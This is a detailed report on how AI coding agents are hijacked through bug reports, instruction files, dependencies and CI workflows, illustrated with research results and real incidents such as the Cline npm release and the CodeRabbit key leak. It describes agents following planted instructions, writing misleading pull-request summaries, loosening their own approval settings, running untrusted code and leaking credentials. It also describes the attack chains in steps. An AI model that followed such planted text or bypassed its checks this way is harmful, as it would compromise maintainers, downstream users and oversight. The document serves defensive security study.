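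| Attacker's dependency | The fix uses a small tax package that the attacker publishes | A new name in the list of packages |
| Weakened check | The library stops comparing bank details with the customer's record | A few deleted or loosened lines |
| Edited test or build file | A test no longer covers refunds, or the build script fetches an extra file | Changes outside the invoicing code |
| Edited instruction file | New guidance tells agents to skip one folder when they review code | A text file, if the pull request includes it at all |

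### A working fix with a flaw beside it

A flawed fix is hard to catch because it also does what the maintainer wanted. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 750 altered bug reports based on 150 real bugs. Each report described the real bug, then asked for an extra function that contained a vulnerability, presented as routine maintenance. The five kinds of vulnerability included running outside commands and protecting sensitive values with an outdated method. The reports stated these requests as ordinary requirements and didn't depend on hidden text.

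An attack counted as a success only if the patch passed the required tests and the repaired code actually used the planted function. On average, 51.7% of attacks succeeded across agents based on GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R. All three added the vulnerability in at least 75% of cases, but about a third of those patches failed the tests. The altered reports didn't make the real bugs much harder to fix. GPT-5-Mini fixed more of them with the altered reports (63.5%) than with the originals (55.3%), perhaps because the altered reports gave more detailed guidance.

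The researchers kept only reports that had already worked on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro, so 51.7% is the rate for attacks already known to work on one agent. None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026. The planted functions took the attacker's input from environment variables, and someone who can set those on a client firm's machine probably has easier ways to do harm. The study is therefore better evidence that agents will write such code, and that tests won't catch it, than that these particular flaws would be useful to an attacker.

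Automated security checks missed many of the flaws. Semgrep, a tool that scans code for known dangerous patterns, flagged between 31.6% and 39.6% of the successful attacks, and a similar tool called Bandit flagged at most 13.2%. Language models did better when they received the bug report, the patch and the scan results together. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 75.8% of cases correctly. The study didn't include human reviewers. A person might ask why a rounding fix needs to run outside commands, but could find an explanation in the bug report, which includes a request for the function.

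How the bug report is written seems to matter. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) describes an earlier attack, SWExploit, that also rewrites genuine bug reports to get working patches with hidden vulnerabilities. When Trad and colleagues ran a partly reconstructed set of those reports on the same three models, 18.8% to 26.4% succeeded. The two sets used different bugs, so the comparison is rough.

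### When the agent believes the bug report

An agent can also write a bad fix because it relies on a false explanation of the bug. The assistant in the first IBM penetration test worked in two stages, and a developer started each stage by tagging the issue. In the first stage, one or more agents looked for the cause, and a "judge" chose a diagnosis by majority vote or with a language model. In the second, one or more agents wrote edits, and a model picked the best.

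Eykholt and colleagues found that the assistant didn't try to reproduce the bug, and that it often followed the issue when it conflicted with the code. On the invoicing library, a stranger might falsely report that the bank-details check crashes, and the assistant might make the check optional to fix the supposed crash. A judge that chooses between agents offers little protection, because they have all read the same false report.

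The paper gives no success rate, and the assistant ran on open-source models available in 2025. Current products may be more sceptical.

Tagging an issue is better understood as permission for the agent to propose a change, because the maintainer expects to judge the change when the pull request arrives. The assistant's makers told the testers that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". They are right that tagging is deliberate and that someone has to take responsibility for starting the agent, but hidden instructions undermine that consent. So does a false error message in plain sight, because the maintainer is agreeing to the repair of a fault that doesn't exist.

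### Looser checks, edited tests and new packages

*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) gives separate results for several forms of change. The researchers submitted 51 hostile issues to copies of GitHub repositories, where a coding agent called SWE-agent opened a pull request for every one. They then reviewed the patches by hand:

- Ten of 14 attempts to insert the attacker's own logic succeeded.
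- Thirteen of 14 attempts to bring back a vulnerability that the project had already fixed succeeded.
- All ten attempts on the automated build and test setup succeeded, adding logic that could leak secrets or run an attacker's code if the test environment was poorly isolated.

The paper's overall success rate of 90.2% is less informative because it also counts issues that only wasted computing time or reviewers' effort. The numbers for each form are small, but removing a protection appears to be at least as easy as adding a flaw.

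Weakening a security check may also be easier to justify. Such checks exist to reject input, so a complaint that one rejects too much looks like an ordinary bug report. An attacker could report that the invoicing library refuses valid account numbers containing spaces, and the agent could respond by making the library accept almost any input. The reviewer would see shorter code and passing tests, unless an existing test covered this weakness.

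If there is such a test, the agent may edit it. The edit isn't suspicious in itself, since a genuine fix often changes the expected results. When the agent corrects how the library rounds sales tax, some of the totals in the tests have to change. A reviewer who sees twelve new totals has to work out whether all twelve follow from the correction.

Harmful code in a new dependency doesn't appear in the pull request. The reviewer sees a package name and a version, and if the project accepts newer versions automatically, the attacker can publish a harmful one after the review. Agents seem to readily install packages that an issue recommends. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who blogs about coding agents, summarises a benchmark called IssueTrojanBench that tested Cursor, Claude Code and the desktop version of Codex with malicious issues. Attempts to get an agent to install a harmful package succeeded 96.6%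 of the time, and attempts to make it create hidden scripts disguised as test tools succeeded 59.8% of the time. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve some caution.

Adding a package to the project's list of dependencies affects the client firms, while installing it only where the agent runs does not. But an agent that installs a package to make its fix work has a good reason to add it to the list too.

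Filters that look for suspicious commands may not help much, because coding agents routinely install packages. In one NVIDIA test, Cursor's built-in guardrails blocked a direct attempt to inject a command through an issue. Cursor then installed a malicious Python package from a pull request, and the package's hidden code ran during installation.

### Instructions that last beyond the session

Unlike most harmful changes, which affect the product, a change to an instruction file affects the agent, so later sessions can produce harmful code even if a maintainer has closed the original issue. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) points out that people commonly treat AGENTS.md as a defence because it holds rules the agent must follow. An agent that can write to the file can be led to weaken those rules. In the benchmark, attacks of this general kind, which changed an agent's configuration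 to switch off safety prompts, succeeded 84.7% of the time.

A demonstration by Li and colleagues shows that planted text can trigger a tool call even when the model recognises the attack. A maintainer asked Cline to check an issue, warned it about planted instructions, and told it to print any it found instead of following them. The model printed the planted text as asked, but Cline's harness finds tool calls by looking for certain tags in the model's ordinary output. The text contained those tags, so the harness treated it as a request to write two files.

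One file became guidance for later sessions and listed two named accounts as belonging to security experts whose pull requests needed no review. The other was Cline's own configuration, which was now set to approve commands automatically. The maintainer had allowed Cline only to read and edit files, but Cline could remove that limit for the next session by editing its configuration.

A model can also refuse a planted instruction without removing it. In another post, Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes *Bad Memory*, a University of Washington study from July 2026 that planted attacks in the memory and instruction files of Claude Code and Codex. The most capable models refused to carry out the attacks but didn't remove them, so a weaker model used in a later session might still carry them out.

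### A dependency that rewrote Codex's instructions

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test that combines several of these forms. The company's researchers wrote a small program that prints a greeting and gave it a malicious library as a dependency. The attack then worked like this:

1. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting, and Codex began the task in an isolated environment with the agent's internet access switched off.
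2. The build ran the library, which checked whether it was running inside Codex. Elsewhere it behaved normally, so a developer who tried it on an ordinary machine would have noticed nothing.
3. Inside Codex, the library wrote a new AGENTS.md.
4. Codex loaded the file as project guidance and followed it. It added a five-minute pause at the start of the program, along with a comment asking any AI that summarised the pull request to leave the pause out.
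5. Codex opened a pull request whose summary didn't mention the pause.

The planted guidance also told Codex to ignore the developer's request but to use it as the description of the work. The altered program that NVIDIA published still has the old greeting, so the pull request seems to have described a new greeting that wasn't in the code, without mentioning what Codex had actually changed.

The pause was a harmless stand-in for harmful code. Anyone who ran the program or read its few lines would notice it, and NVIDIA didn't test whether a human reviewer would miss it. But busy reviewers use summaries to decide which parts of a large change to read closely, so a false summary could matter much more in a real project.

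### Does this add to the risk of a bad dependency?

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised dependency and pointed out that a reviewer can see the changed lines. NVIDIA replied that manual review has limits. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly raise the existing risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment when it published the test. Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) dates the publication to 20 April 2026.

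OpenAI is largely right about the library in the test. The library was part of the finished program, so an attacker could have put the pause in the library itself, and the pause would have run on every user's machine without involving Codex. Attacking through the agent takes more steps and exposes the evidence to a reviewer.

The argument is weaker for packages that don't ship with the product. Many dependencies are test tools or other developer aids that the client firms never receive. If such a package can steer the agent, it can get harmful code into a product that doesn't include the package. That code stays after the project removes the package, and a search for the package's name won't find it.

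Isolation also has limited benefit because a pull request is meant to leave the isolated environment. A malicious package could edit the source files without the agent's help, but its author usually wouldn't know the project when writing the edit. The agent can fit the change to the code and write a misleading description of it. So the agent seems to add little risk if the package ships with the product, and considerably more if it doesn't.

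Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Novee Security later found a similar weakness in OpenAI's own repository. An attacker could exploit it without a bad dependency by starting with a GitHub issue and using a writable AGENTS.md to carry instructions from one stage of an automated workflow to the next. OpenAI's 2025 reply doesn't cover this case, because the attacker has no code running beforehand. OpenAI separated the stages and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, which suggests it now takes the risk from this file more seriously, at least in automated workflows.

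### Turning the agent that reviews

If a project adds a second agent to check the first one's work, that agent also reads text from outsiders, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it without touching the agent that writes code. Isbarov and colleagues showed this in pull-request tests with a planted instruction file, and Li and colleagues carried such an attack through to a merge.

In one demonstration, a maintainer of a web server used Codex to review every pull request. If Codex judged a change correct, the workflow approved and merged it automatically. The project's AGENTS.md contained an instruction to run the full test suite and a rule against passing data from web requests to the system's command line.

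The attacker's pull request added a diagnostics page that broke this rule. Anyone who visited the page could run commands on the server. The attacker put the dangerous code in a new folder for outside packages and added an override file, which Codex loads in place of AGENTS.md. In the override, the attacker told Codex not to inspect that folder, to run only the core tests, and to treat the change as ready if those tests passed. Codex found no vulnerabilities, and the workflow merged the code.

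When the researchers submitted the same code without the override file, Codex reported the vulnerability and asked for changes. This shows that Codex could recognise the flaw and that the override had stopped it from looking. The workflow's own prompt was the same both times, so a maintainer who checked only the prompt would have found nothing wrong.

This demonstration used a project built for the purpose and gives no success rate. The automatic merge also made the result worse than it would be in many projects. If a person had been required to merge the change, the attacker would have gained only a favourable review, though a maintainer who sees "no vulnerabilities found" may read the code less carefully.

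The forged guidance in the Cline demonstration could have a similar effect later. An attacker could use an issue to plant the rule that certain accounts need no review, then open a harmful pull request from one of those accounts, and neither step would look like a complete attack.

### Two hundred attempts on the invoicing library

Suppose the library's agent follows a planted instruction 5% of the time, and the resulting change passes review 10% of the time. Both figures are invented. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

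q = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.005 and 200 attempts, this is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The expected number of successes is one, but the attacker still has about a 37% chance of getting none.

The formula assumes that nobody reacts to the failed attempts and that each attempt has a fresh chance of working. Changing these assumptions makes a large difference, even with the same 5% and 10%:

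| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attempts are independent and nobody reacts | 63% |
| The project switches the agent off the first time a reviewer rejects a harmful change | 10% |
| The same, but reviewers recognise only half of the rejected changes as attacks | 18% |
| Nobody reacts, but the agent either always follows this attacker's text or never does | 5% |
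| The reviewer also either always misses this kind of change or never does | 0.5% |

Detection matters because most harmful changes fail at review, where a person can see them. With 200 attempts, at least one harmful change will almost certainly reach the reviewer. If the project stops the agent after the first rejection, the attacker has only a 10% chance of getting that first change through, and further attempts hardly help. But the project will stop the agent only if the reviewer recognises the attack. A maintainer who thinks the agent has written a poor fix will reject it and let the agent keep running.

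Repeated attempts can also fail for the same reason. If a model reliably ignores a planted paragraph, sending it 200 times gains the attacker very little. In the GitHub tests by Isbarov and colleagues, each attack gave the same result on a given model in all five runs, which suggests that attempts with the same text are far from independent. Li and colleagues note that many steps in their attacks are deterministic. The harness loads the planted file every time, and chance mainly affects how the model responds to it.

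An attacker can get around both problems by practising in private, as the IBM testers described. If practice raised the agent's compliance from 5% to 50%, each public attempt would succeed 5% of the time, and 20 independent attempts would give a 64% chance of success. The attacker could also practise making the change look harmless. If a request resembles ordinary maintenance, the agent may be more likely to follow it and the change may be more likely to pass review, so multiplying the two average rates may understate the risk.

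Even 20 attempts is a lot for this library, because a maintainer has to label every issue before the agent reads it. A project that starts its agent automatically on each new issue gives an attacker many more chances.

Shared weaknesses can also let an attacker harm many projects at once. Suppose 200 projects use the same agent, the attacker sends the same issue to each, and there is a 5% chance that the agent writes the harmful change in all of them and a 95% chance that it writes it in none. If the agent writes the change, reviewers would miss it in about 20 projects, so the average is still one altered project per attack.

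## How a hijacked agent gives away credentials that can write

An attacker can alter the invoicing library without getting a harmful change past its reviewers, by planting text that makes the agent reveal a credential and then using that credential from another computer. Suppose again that the agent follows planted text 5% of the time and that reviewers miss a harmful change 10% of the time. Twenty independent attempts to get a change through review would have about a 10% chance of altering the code. If the agent leaks a useful credential whenever it follows the text, the attacker bypasses review, and 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of success.

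Stealing a credential also lets the attacker bypass the harness, which may be the only thing stopping the agent from publishing a release. The attacker still needs a credential that the agent can read, a way to send it out, and enough time to use it before it expires.

### Why a runner keeps secrets close to the agent

An agent on a CI runner needs at least one secret, because the harness has to authenticate to the model provider. The workflow usually adds a GitHub token. Programs often receive such secrets as environment variables and pass them to every program they start, so a shell command the agent runs can read them unless the harness removes them first.

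Anthropic's ready-made workflow removed credentials from shell commands when outsiders could start the agent. Microsoft found that this didn't protect against the agent's file-reading tool, which ran inside the harness's own process and could read the Anthropic API key there. In a lab test, planted text got the agent to reveal the key, and GitHub's secret scanner, which looks for known credential formats, didn't catch it. On a runner, the ability to read files can therefore be enough to expose a credential. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking the tool's access to certain system files.

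Getting a secret out is often easy, since an agent that answers issues can usually post text that anyone can read. Some agents can also fetch web pages, including pages on the attacker's server. A public project's workflow file is also public, so before filing an issue, an attacker can check which of these things the agent can do.

In December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described this kind of theft in a workflow that Google used to sort issues for Gemini CLI, its coding agent. The workflow copied each issue into the prompt. The agent could edit issues and had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token with write access, so text planted in an issue could make it write those credentials there. Google had prevented the text from running as code, but the model could still follow it as an instruction. Google's mistake was to combine text from strangers, valuable secrets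 and a public place to write in one job.

Daelman's employer, Aikido Security, tested the attack on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days. Aikido also found the pattern at at least five unnamed Fortune 500 companies, but had confirmed a working attack in only some of the affected workflows. Aikido sells a scanner that looks for such workflows.

### Cline: from sorting issues to publishing a release

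Cline is an open-source coding agent for editors and the terminal that had recently reached five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its makers added a workflow in which Claude read every new issue and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, the company's account, that the job could read the code and write to issues but couldn't push code. It looked fairly harmless from its GitHub permissions, but Claude could also run shell commands.

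Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered the weakness later that month. According to his own account, adnanthekhan's *Clinejection*, an attacker could get from an issue to the publishing credentials in four steps:

1. The workflow copied the issue's title into the prompt. A planted title could lead Claude to install a package of the attacker's choice, which would run the attacker's code on the runner.
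2. That code could replace files in the repository's cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded files so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. Any workflow that runs on the default branch can write to this cache.
3. Another workflow published a test version of Cline every night. It would load the altered files from the cache and run them.
4. The nightly workflow held credentials for npm and two extension marketplaces, and the attacker's code could copy them.

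Those credentials could also publish Cline's ordinary releases, because the marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline used the same npm package for nightly and ordinary versions. The decisive mistake was letting a job with publishing credentials rely on a cache that a job open to strangers could write to. A maintainer who checked only the issue agent's permissions would have missed it.

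Khan tested the first step in a copy of the repository, where Claude ran his code every time. Cline didn't act on his report until he made it public:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw privately, then follows up three times over the next five weeks |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests someone has tampered with the cache |
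| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan they have working npm and Open VSX credentials, and he warns Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 am Pacific time | Someone uses a Cline npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool |
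| 17 February, 11:23 am | Cline publishes a clean version; it also revokes the token that morning |

Cline deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February. It then checked an npm page that lists an organisation's tokens and saw none active, but the page didn't show the exposed one. Switching off a hijacked agent doesn't revoke credentials that have already been stolen, and someone used this token eight days after the agent was gone.

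The unauthorised version differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script that also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Automated build machines download packages too, so the number of people affected was probably lower. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline compared its releases since December with its source code and build records and found no other unauthorised version. Its editor extensions were unaffected.

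Opinions differ on how serious this was. Rizwan calls the added script benign. In The Hacker News (2026), Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rates the overall impact as low, partly because the script didn't start OpenClaw's background service. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the release as malicious code. The damage seems small, but the attacker could have made the script install something that stole passwords.

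How the attacker got the token is less certain. Rizwan presents the issue agent as the way in but doesn't identify an issue used in the attack. Khan calls it the most obvious path but doesn't claim to know. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly". An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, gives a more definite explanation, that someone found Khan's test material before he published it and used it against the issue agent. If that is right, a hijacked agent with no permission to change code gave an outsider the means to change what thousands of machines installed.

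Rizwan compares Cline's original setup to giving every GitHub user access to the company's shell. Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system in which each release job proves its identity.

### Who counts as a trusted user

Cline had switched off a check in Anthropic's workflow that normally allows only users with write access to start the agent. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) found a way past the check when it was on. The check let any GitHub app through, whatever its permissions, apparently on the assumption that a repository's administrators had installed it. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue on any public repository, even if nobody has installed it there. A second check required a human user when a maintainer called on Claude in a comment,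 but automated jobs lacked that check.

The runner also held a credential that GitHub can give a workflow to request signed proof of its identity. Anthropic's server accepts this proof and returns a token for its Claude app, which can change code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. An attacker who stole the credential could get the same token. A job with read-only access to the code can therefore still lead to full write access if it can make that exchange.

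Anthropic used a similar job in the repository that holds the workflow's own code. An attacker who got into that repository could have altered the workflow for other projects, at least those that pick up new versions automatically. RyotaK shows a test commit he made using the flaw but reports no attacks that used this bypass. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 16 January 2026, four days after his report.

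He also found that an agent meant only to label issues could lead to full write access. Anthropic's example workflow for this job let anyone start the agent, and its token could edit issues but not code. The attack had two stages:

1. A stranger's issue got the labelling agent to print its token in the run's public summary.
2. The attacker waited for a maintainer to open an issue that called on a second agent with wider access, then used the stolen token to rewrite the issue before that agent read it. The second agent treated the altered text as the maintainer's and revealed the credential that leads to the full write token.

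The second workflow checked who had started the run but not who had last edited the text. The attack depends on timing, because the attacker has to find a suitable issue while the stolen token still works. Anthropic now ignores edits made after a run starts and has switched off the public summary by default. It also strips secrets from the programs that Claude Code starts.

Anthropic had warned in its documentation that letting anyone start the agent was risky, and recommended it only for jobs with very few permissions, such as labelling. RyotaK thinks even that is unsafe. He says he has reported about 50 flaws that let attackers get around Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Anthropic paid him $4,800 for the findings in the article. He argues that rewards for this kind of research are too low given the damage such flaws could do.

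A maintainer who starts an agent can also approve more than they intended. The security company Tenable found that when a maintainer started the agent on a stranger's pull request, Anthropic's workflow loaded a settings file from that pull request. The file could define an outside tool, which then started without approval and had access to the workflow's secrets, so an attacker didn't need to persuade the model of anything. Tenable reported this on 12 February 2026, and the next day an automated account on HackerOne, a site that handles flaw reports, classed it as a configuration issue. Tenable disputed that, and version 1.0.78 of the workflow fixed the flaw.

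### More protection, but the same way out

GitHub gives its Copilot cloud agent more protection than most agents have. It filters secrets from the agent's environment, scans for credentials and restricts network access. In April 2026, Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control that got past all three, according to a copy of his post on ThreatCluster. The attack sends credentials out through GitHub, where strangers can read public pages. A firewall can't do much about that, because the agent has to reach GitHub to do its work.

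SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University helped Guan. His Gemini test resembled the one in PromptPwnd. Text planted in an issue led Google's agent to publish its own API key on GitHub, and Google paid a $1,337 reward. Google had fixed its own repository months earlier, but the same weakness evidently remained in the workflow it offered to others. These were demonstrations, and Guan reported the Gemini flaw to Google instead of exploiting it.

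Elad Meged of Novee Security went further and attacked the vendors' own repositories. He disclosed the attacks in late July and presented the details at the Black Hat security conference in August. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that they worked with default configurations. They are therefore harder to blame on careless customers than the Cline incident, in which Cline had chosen a setting that Anthropic warned about.

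Witts describes the common weakness as a failed "trust handoff". At OpenAI, for example, the later stage of the workflow trusted a file because it came from the project's earlier stage, even though a stranger's issue had influenced its contents.

The results varied in severity. According to Witts' summary, Meged stole secrets from the repositories of all three vendors. Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) reports more specifically that an account with no privileges could run code on Anthropic's and Google's runners, but at OpenAI could only take over the agent's next scheduled run. Underhill also lists credential theft and supply-chain attacks among the possible consequences. Neither Meged nor Guan is known to have harmed anyone downstream, so Cline is the only one of these cases in which outsiders received an altered release.

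Attackers have tried similar methods on working agents, though. Microsoft began its research after it saw injection attempts in public repositories. In one, an issue disguised as a feature request led an agent to add hidden code to a page in a copy of a large documentation project. If someone had merged the change, the page could have sent the attacker visitors' session tokens, which keep them logged in. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to practise.

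### A developer's machine

Unlike a temporary runner, a developer's computer can hold credentials for months, and an agent in the developer's editor or terminal can usually read them. If a maintainer of the invoicing library publishes releases from that computer, its credentials may be more useful to an attacker than anything on the project's runner.

In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, showed how an unfamiliar project could reach those credentials. Their demonstration for Mozilla's 0DIN began with a developer who asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running:

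1. The agent read the setup notes and installed the project's packages.
2. It tried to use the program, which stopped with an ordinary error message that recommended a setup command.
3. The agent ran the recommended command to fix the error.
4. The setup script fetched a further instruction from a server record that the attacker controlled, and ran it.

This gave the attacker remote control with the developer's own permissions. The attacker could read keys for Anthropic, Amazon's cloud service and GitHub, and could leave a way to get back in later. The harmful instruction was never in the repository, so neither a reviewer nor a scanner would have found it there, and the attacker could change it at any time without changing the project. The setup script printed only two routine lines on the developer's screen.

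The agent followed the project's advice on how to fix the project's own error. A developer might well have done the same, since people often run setup commands they haven't read closely. The agent therefore didn't create this risk, but it found the error, looked up the fix and ran it without giving the developer a reason to stop and check. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show everything a setup command will run, including anything it downloads. They describe one demonstration and no known victims.

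Approval can also remain in force after the approved project changes. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could attach trust to a project's folder, then load changed settings from it without asking again. A developer who approved the invoicing library in January might therefore run settings that an attacker added in June through a contributor's stolen account. Mindgard recommends tying approval to the folder's contents, so that a change in executable settings requires new approval.

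### When the agent approves its own commands

Codex has an option called auto-review that works much like Claude Code's auto mode. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, published in July 2026, tested both on a common defensive task, checking someone else's library for security problems. The researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up locations, then asked the agent to test the copy's security.

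The altered README recommended a script as a security check, and the script started a malicious program. The researchers had added other files to make the program look like a legitimate tool. Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) both inspected the program, classified it as safe and ran it without asking the user. The researchers had designed the files for Claude Code, but they also worked on Codex without any changes.

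The agents examined the program before running it, but they judged it partly by files the attacker had written, and the automated approval didn't make up for that mistake. The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained any prompt injection, but this didn't help, because both models found none.

A cruder attempt had failed against Claude Code a few weeks earlier. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, had planted an instruction telling coding agents to delete tests and code that used the tool. Claude Code noticed the instruction and stopped, though some other agents didn't. The geopy files instead offered the agent a tool that seemed to suit its existing task, which is much harder to recognise as an attack.

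AI Now argues that using AI agents for defence may leave systems less secure than before. Its test supports the narrower conclusion that an agent checking untrusted code shouldn't be able to run that code on a machine with valuable credentials. The researchers ran the agents on a Linux system or in a container and didn't try to break out of a sandbox. An attacker would have gained much less from the same attack in a well-isolated container with no secrets, unless they could also escape it.

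In August 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described researcher Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code running a newer model. Rehberger claims that the attack works 80% of the time. It tricks Claude Code into running code from a downloaded archive without detecting that it will do so. The 80% applies to one attack designed by a skilled researcher, so it isn't a general failure rate for auto mode. But an attacker who gets past auto mode on a maintainer's computer may find credentials that can publish a release.

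## Vendors that hold write access to many customers' repositories

The vendor that runs the invoicing library's hosted agent holds a credential that gives access to the repositories of all its customers, including the library's, whereas the credentials on a maintainer's computer usually give access only to that maintainer's own projects. An attacker who steals the vendor's credential doesn't have to plant an issue or wait for a label. The maintainers can do little to prevent the theft, because it happens on the vendor's server.

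### One key behind every installation

A hosted agent usually connects to GitHub as an app. The vendor registers the app once and keeps its private key, a secret file that proves a request comes from the app. Each customer then installs the app, selects the repositories it may use and accepts the permissions it asks for. The vendor gets no separate password for each customer. Whenever the agent has work to do, the vendor's server uses the key to get a new token:

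1. The server signs a short statement that identifies the app. The statement is valid for at most ten minutes.
2. It sends the statement to GitHub with the number of the customer's installation.
3. GitHub checks the signature and returns an installation token. GitHub gives this token every repository and permission the customer granted, unless the vendor asks for fewer.
4. The agent uses the token to read code, push a branch or post a comment. The token expires after an hour.

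The one-hour limit helps if someone steals a token, but not if they steal the key, because the thief can repeat the first three steps whenever a token expires. According to GitHub, private keys never expire, so the thief keeps this access until the vendor manually deletes the key. A vendor that normally requests narrow tokens is no safer in this respect, since the thief chooses what to request. The thief can also use the key to get a list of customers from GitHub, or to look up a single installation by the name of the customer's organisation.

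A customer can remove the app, but only the vendor can replace its own key. GitHub advises revoking stolen tokens as well, presumably because they could otherwise keep working until they expire, an hour after they were issued.

GitHub recommends storing the key in a vault that signs statements but never releases the key. An intruder on the vendor's server could probably still request signatures, but only while they had access. GitHub also allows vendors to keep the key in an environment variable, but warns that an intruder who reads it gains lasting access. Wilcox (2026), whose employer runs GitHub apps at scale, says that many teams still load the key straight into the running program and that many tutorials show this method.

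### How CodeRabbit's key leaked

CodeRabbit was one of the vendors that kept its key in an environment variable. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how Amiet, who works for Kudelski Security, obtained the key. He reported the flaw in January 2025, and CodeRabbit's review service had over 80,000 installations when he published his account.

CodeRabbit's model reviews pull requests with help from dozens of conventional code-checking tools. One of them, RuboCop, checks Ruby code. A project's RuboCop settings file can name an extension, a program that RuboCop loads and runs. Anyone who can put a settings file and an extension in a pull request can therefore run code wherever RuboCop runs.

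RuboCop should have been in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing worth stealing. CodeRabbit had a sandbox but ran RuboCop outside it, on a production server. Amiet signed up for a free trial, installed the app on his own private repository and opened a pull request with the two files. When CodeRabbit reviewed the pull request, his extension sent the server's environment variables to a machine he controlled. They included the app's private key, keys for Anthropic and OpenAI, a GitLab token, and the address and password of CodeRabbit's database.

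Amiet's attack used ordinary code execution rather than prompt injection, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would not have protected the key. While his code ran, CodeRabbit posted a review warning of a critical security risk in the pull request. Amiet attacked from his own repository as a trial customer, so he didn't need a victim to start the agent.

He and his colleagues stopped early to avoid disrupting the service, which means that some of the post's claims rest on tests and others on inference:

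| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Code from a pull request could run on a production server | Confirmed: the code ran and sent back the server's secrets |
| The stolen key worked | Confirmed: it listed a few customers' installations |
| It could reach CodeRabbit's own private code | Partly confirmed: it listed the company's private repositories, but the post reports no copying |
| It could change customers' code | Inferred from the app's permissions; the post reports no such change |
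| It could do this to a million repositories | Inferred from a figure on CodeRabbit's website |
| An attacker could have entered the database | Inferred from the leaked address and password |

The inference that the key could be used to change code seems sound, because the app's public list of permissions included write access to code. That access would also have let a thief replace the files attached to a release. The claim of a million repositories is weaker. CodeRabbit advertised a million "in review", and Amiet notes that this probably includes projects on GitLab and on customers' own servers, which the GitHub key couldn't access. Each of the 80,000 installations covers at least one repository, so the key probably reached between 80,000 and a million.

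The app couldn't change workflow files at the time. Now that it has that permission, a similar theft could do more damage, though only to customers who have accepted the change. GitHub keeps existing installations on their old permissions until the customer accepts the new ones.

### CodeRabbit's response

*Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), by CodeRabbit's chief executive, was published on the same day in August as Amiet's post and gives a timeline. CodeRabbit confirmed the flaw and disabled RuboCop within an hour of the report on 24 January, replaced the relevant credentials within three hours, and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. An audit found no other service outside the sandbox, and automated checks now prevent anyone from deploying one outside it. Amiet praises the response and says that some other vendors he contacted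 never replied.

CodeRabbit also says it found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data or done anything malicious. The line under the post's headline states more definitely that nobody accessed customer data. The more cautious claim is easier to accept, because neither post states how long RuboCop had been running outside the sandbox or how far back the company's logs went. A thief using the real key would also have looked much like CodeRabbit's own server, at least to GitHub.

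### Qodo: a cloud administrator's key

*How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes two serious flaws in Qodo Merge Pro, another review service. The service had over 15,000 installations, each with write access to the code in at least one repository.

The first flaw was in how the service read a settings file that a customer could put in a repository. It evaluated some values in the file as formulas. Amiet used one to copy the server's environment variables into an ordinary setting. He then asked Qodo to display its settings, and it posted them in a comment. The variables included an Amazon Web Services key with full administrator rights. He reported this in April 2025, and Qodo pushed a fix the next day.

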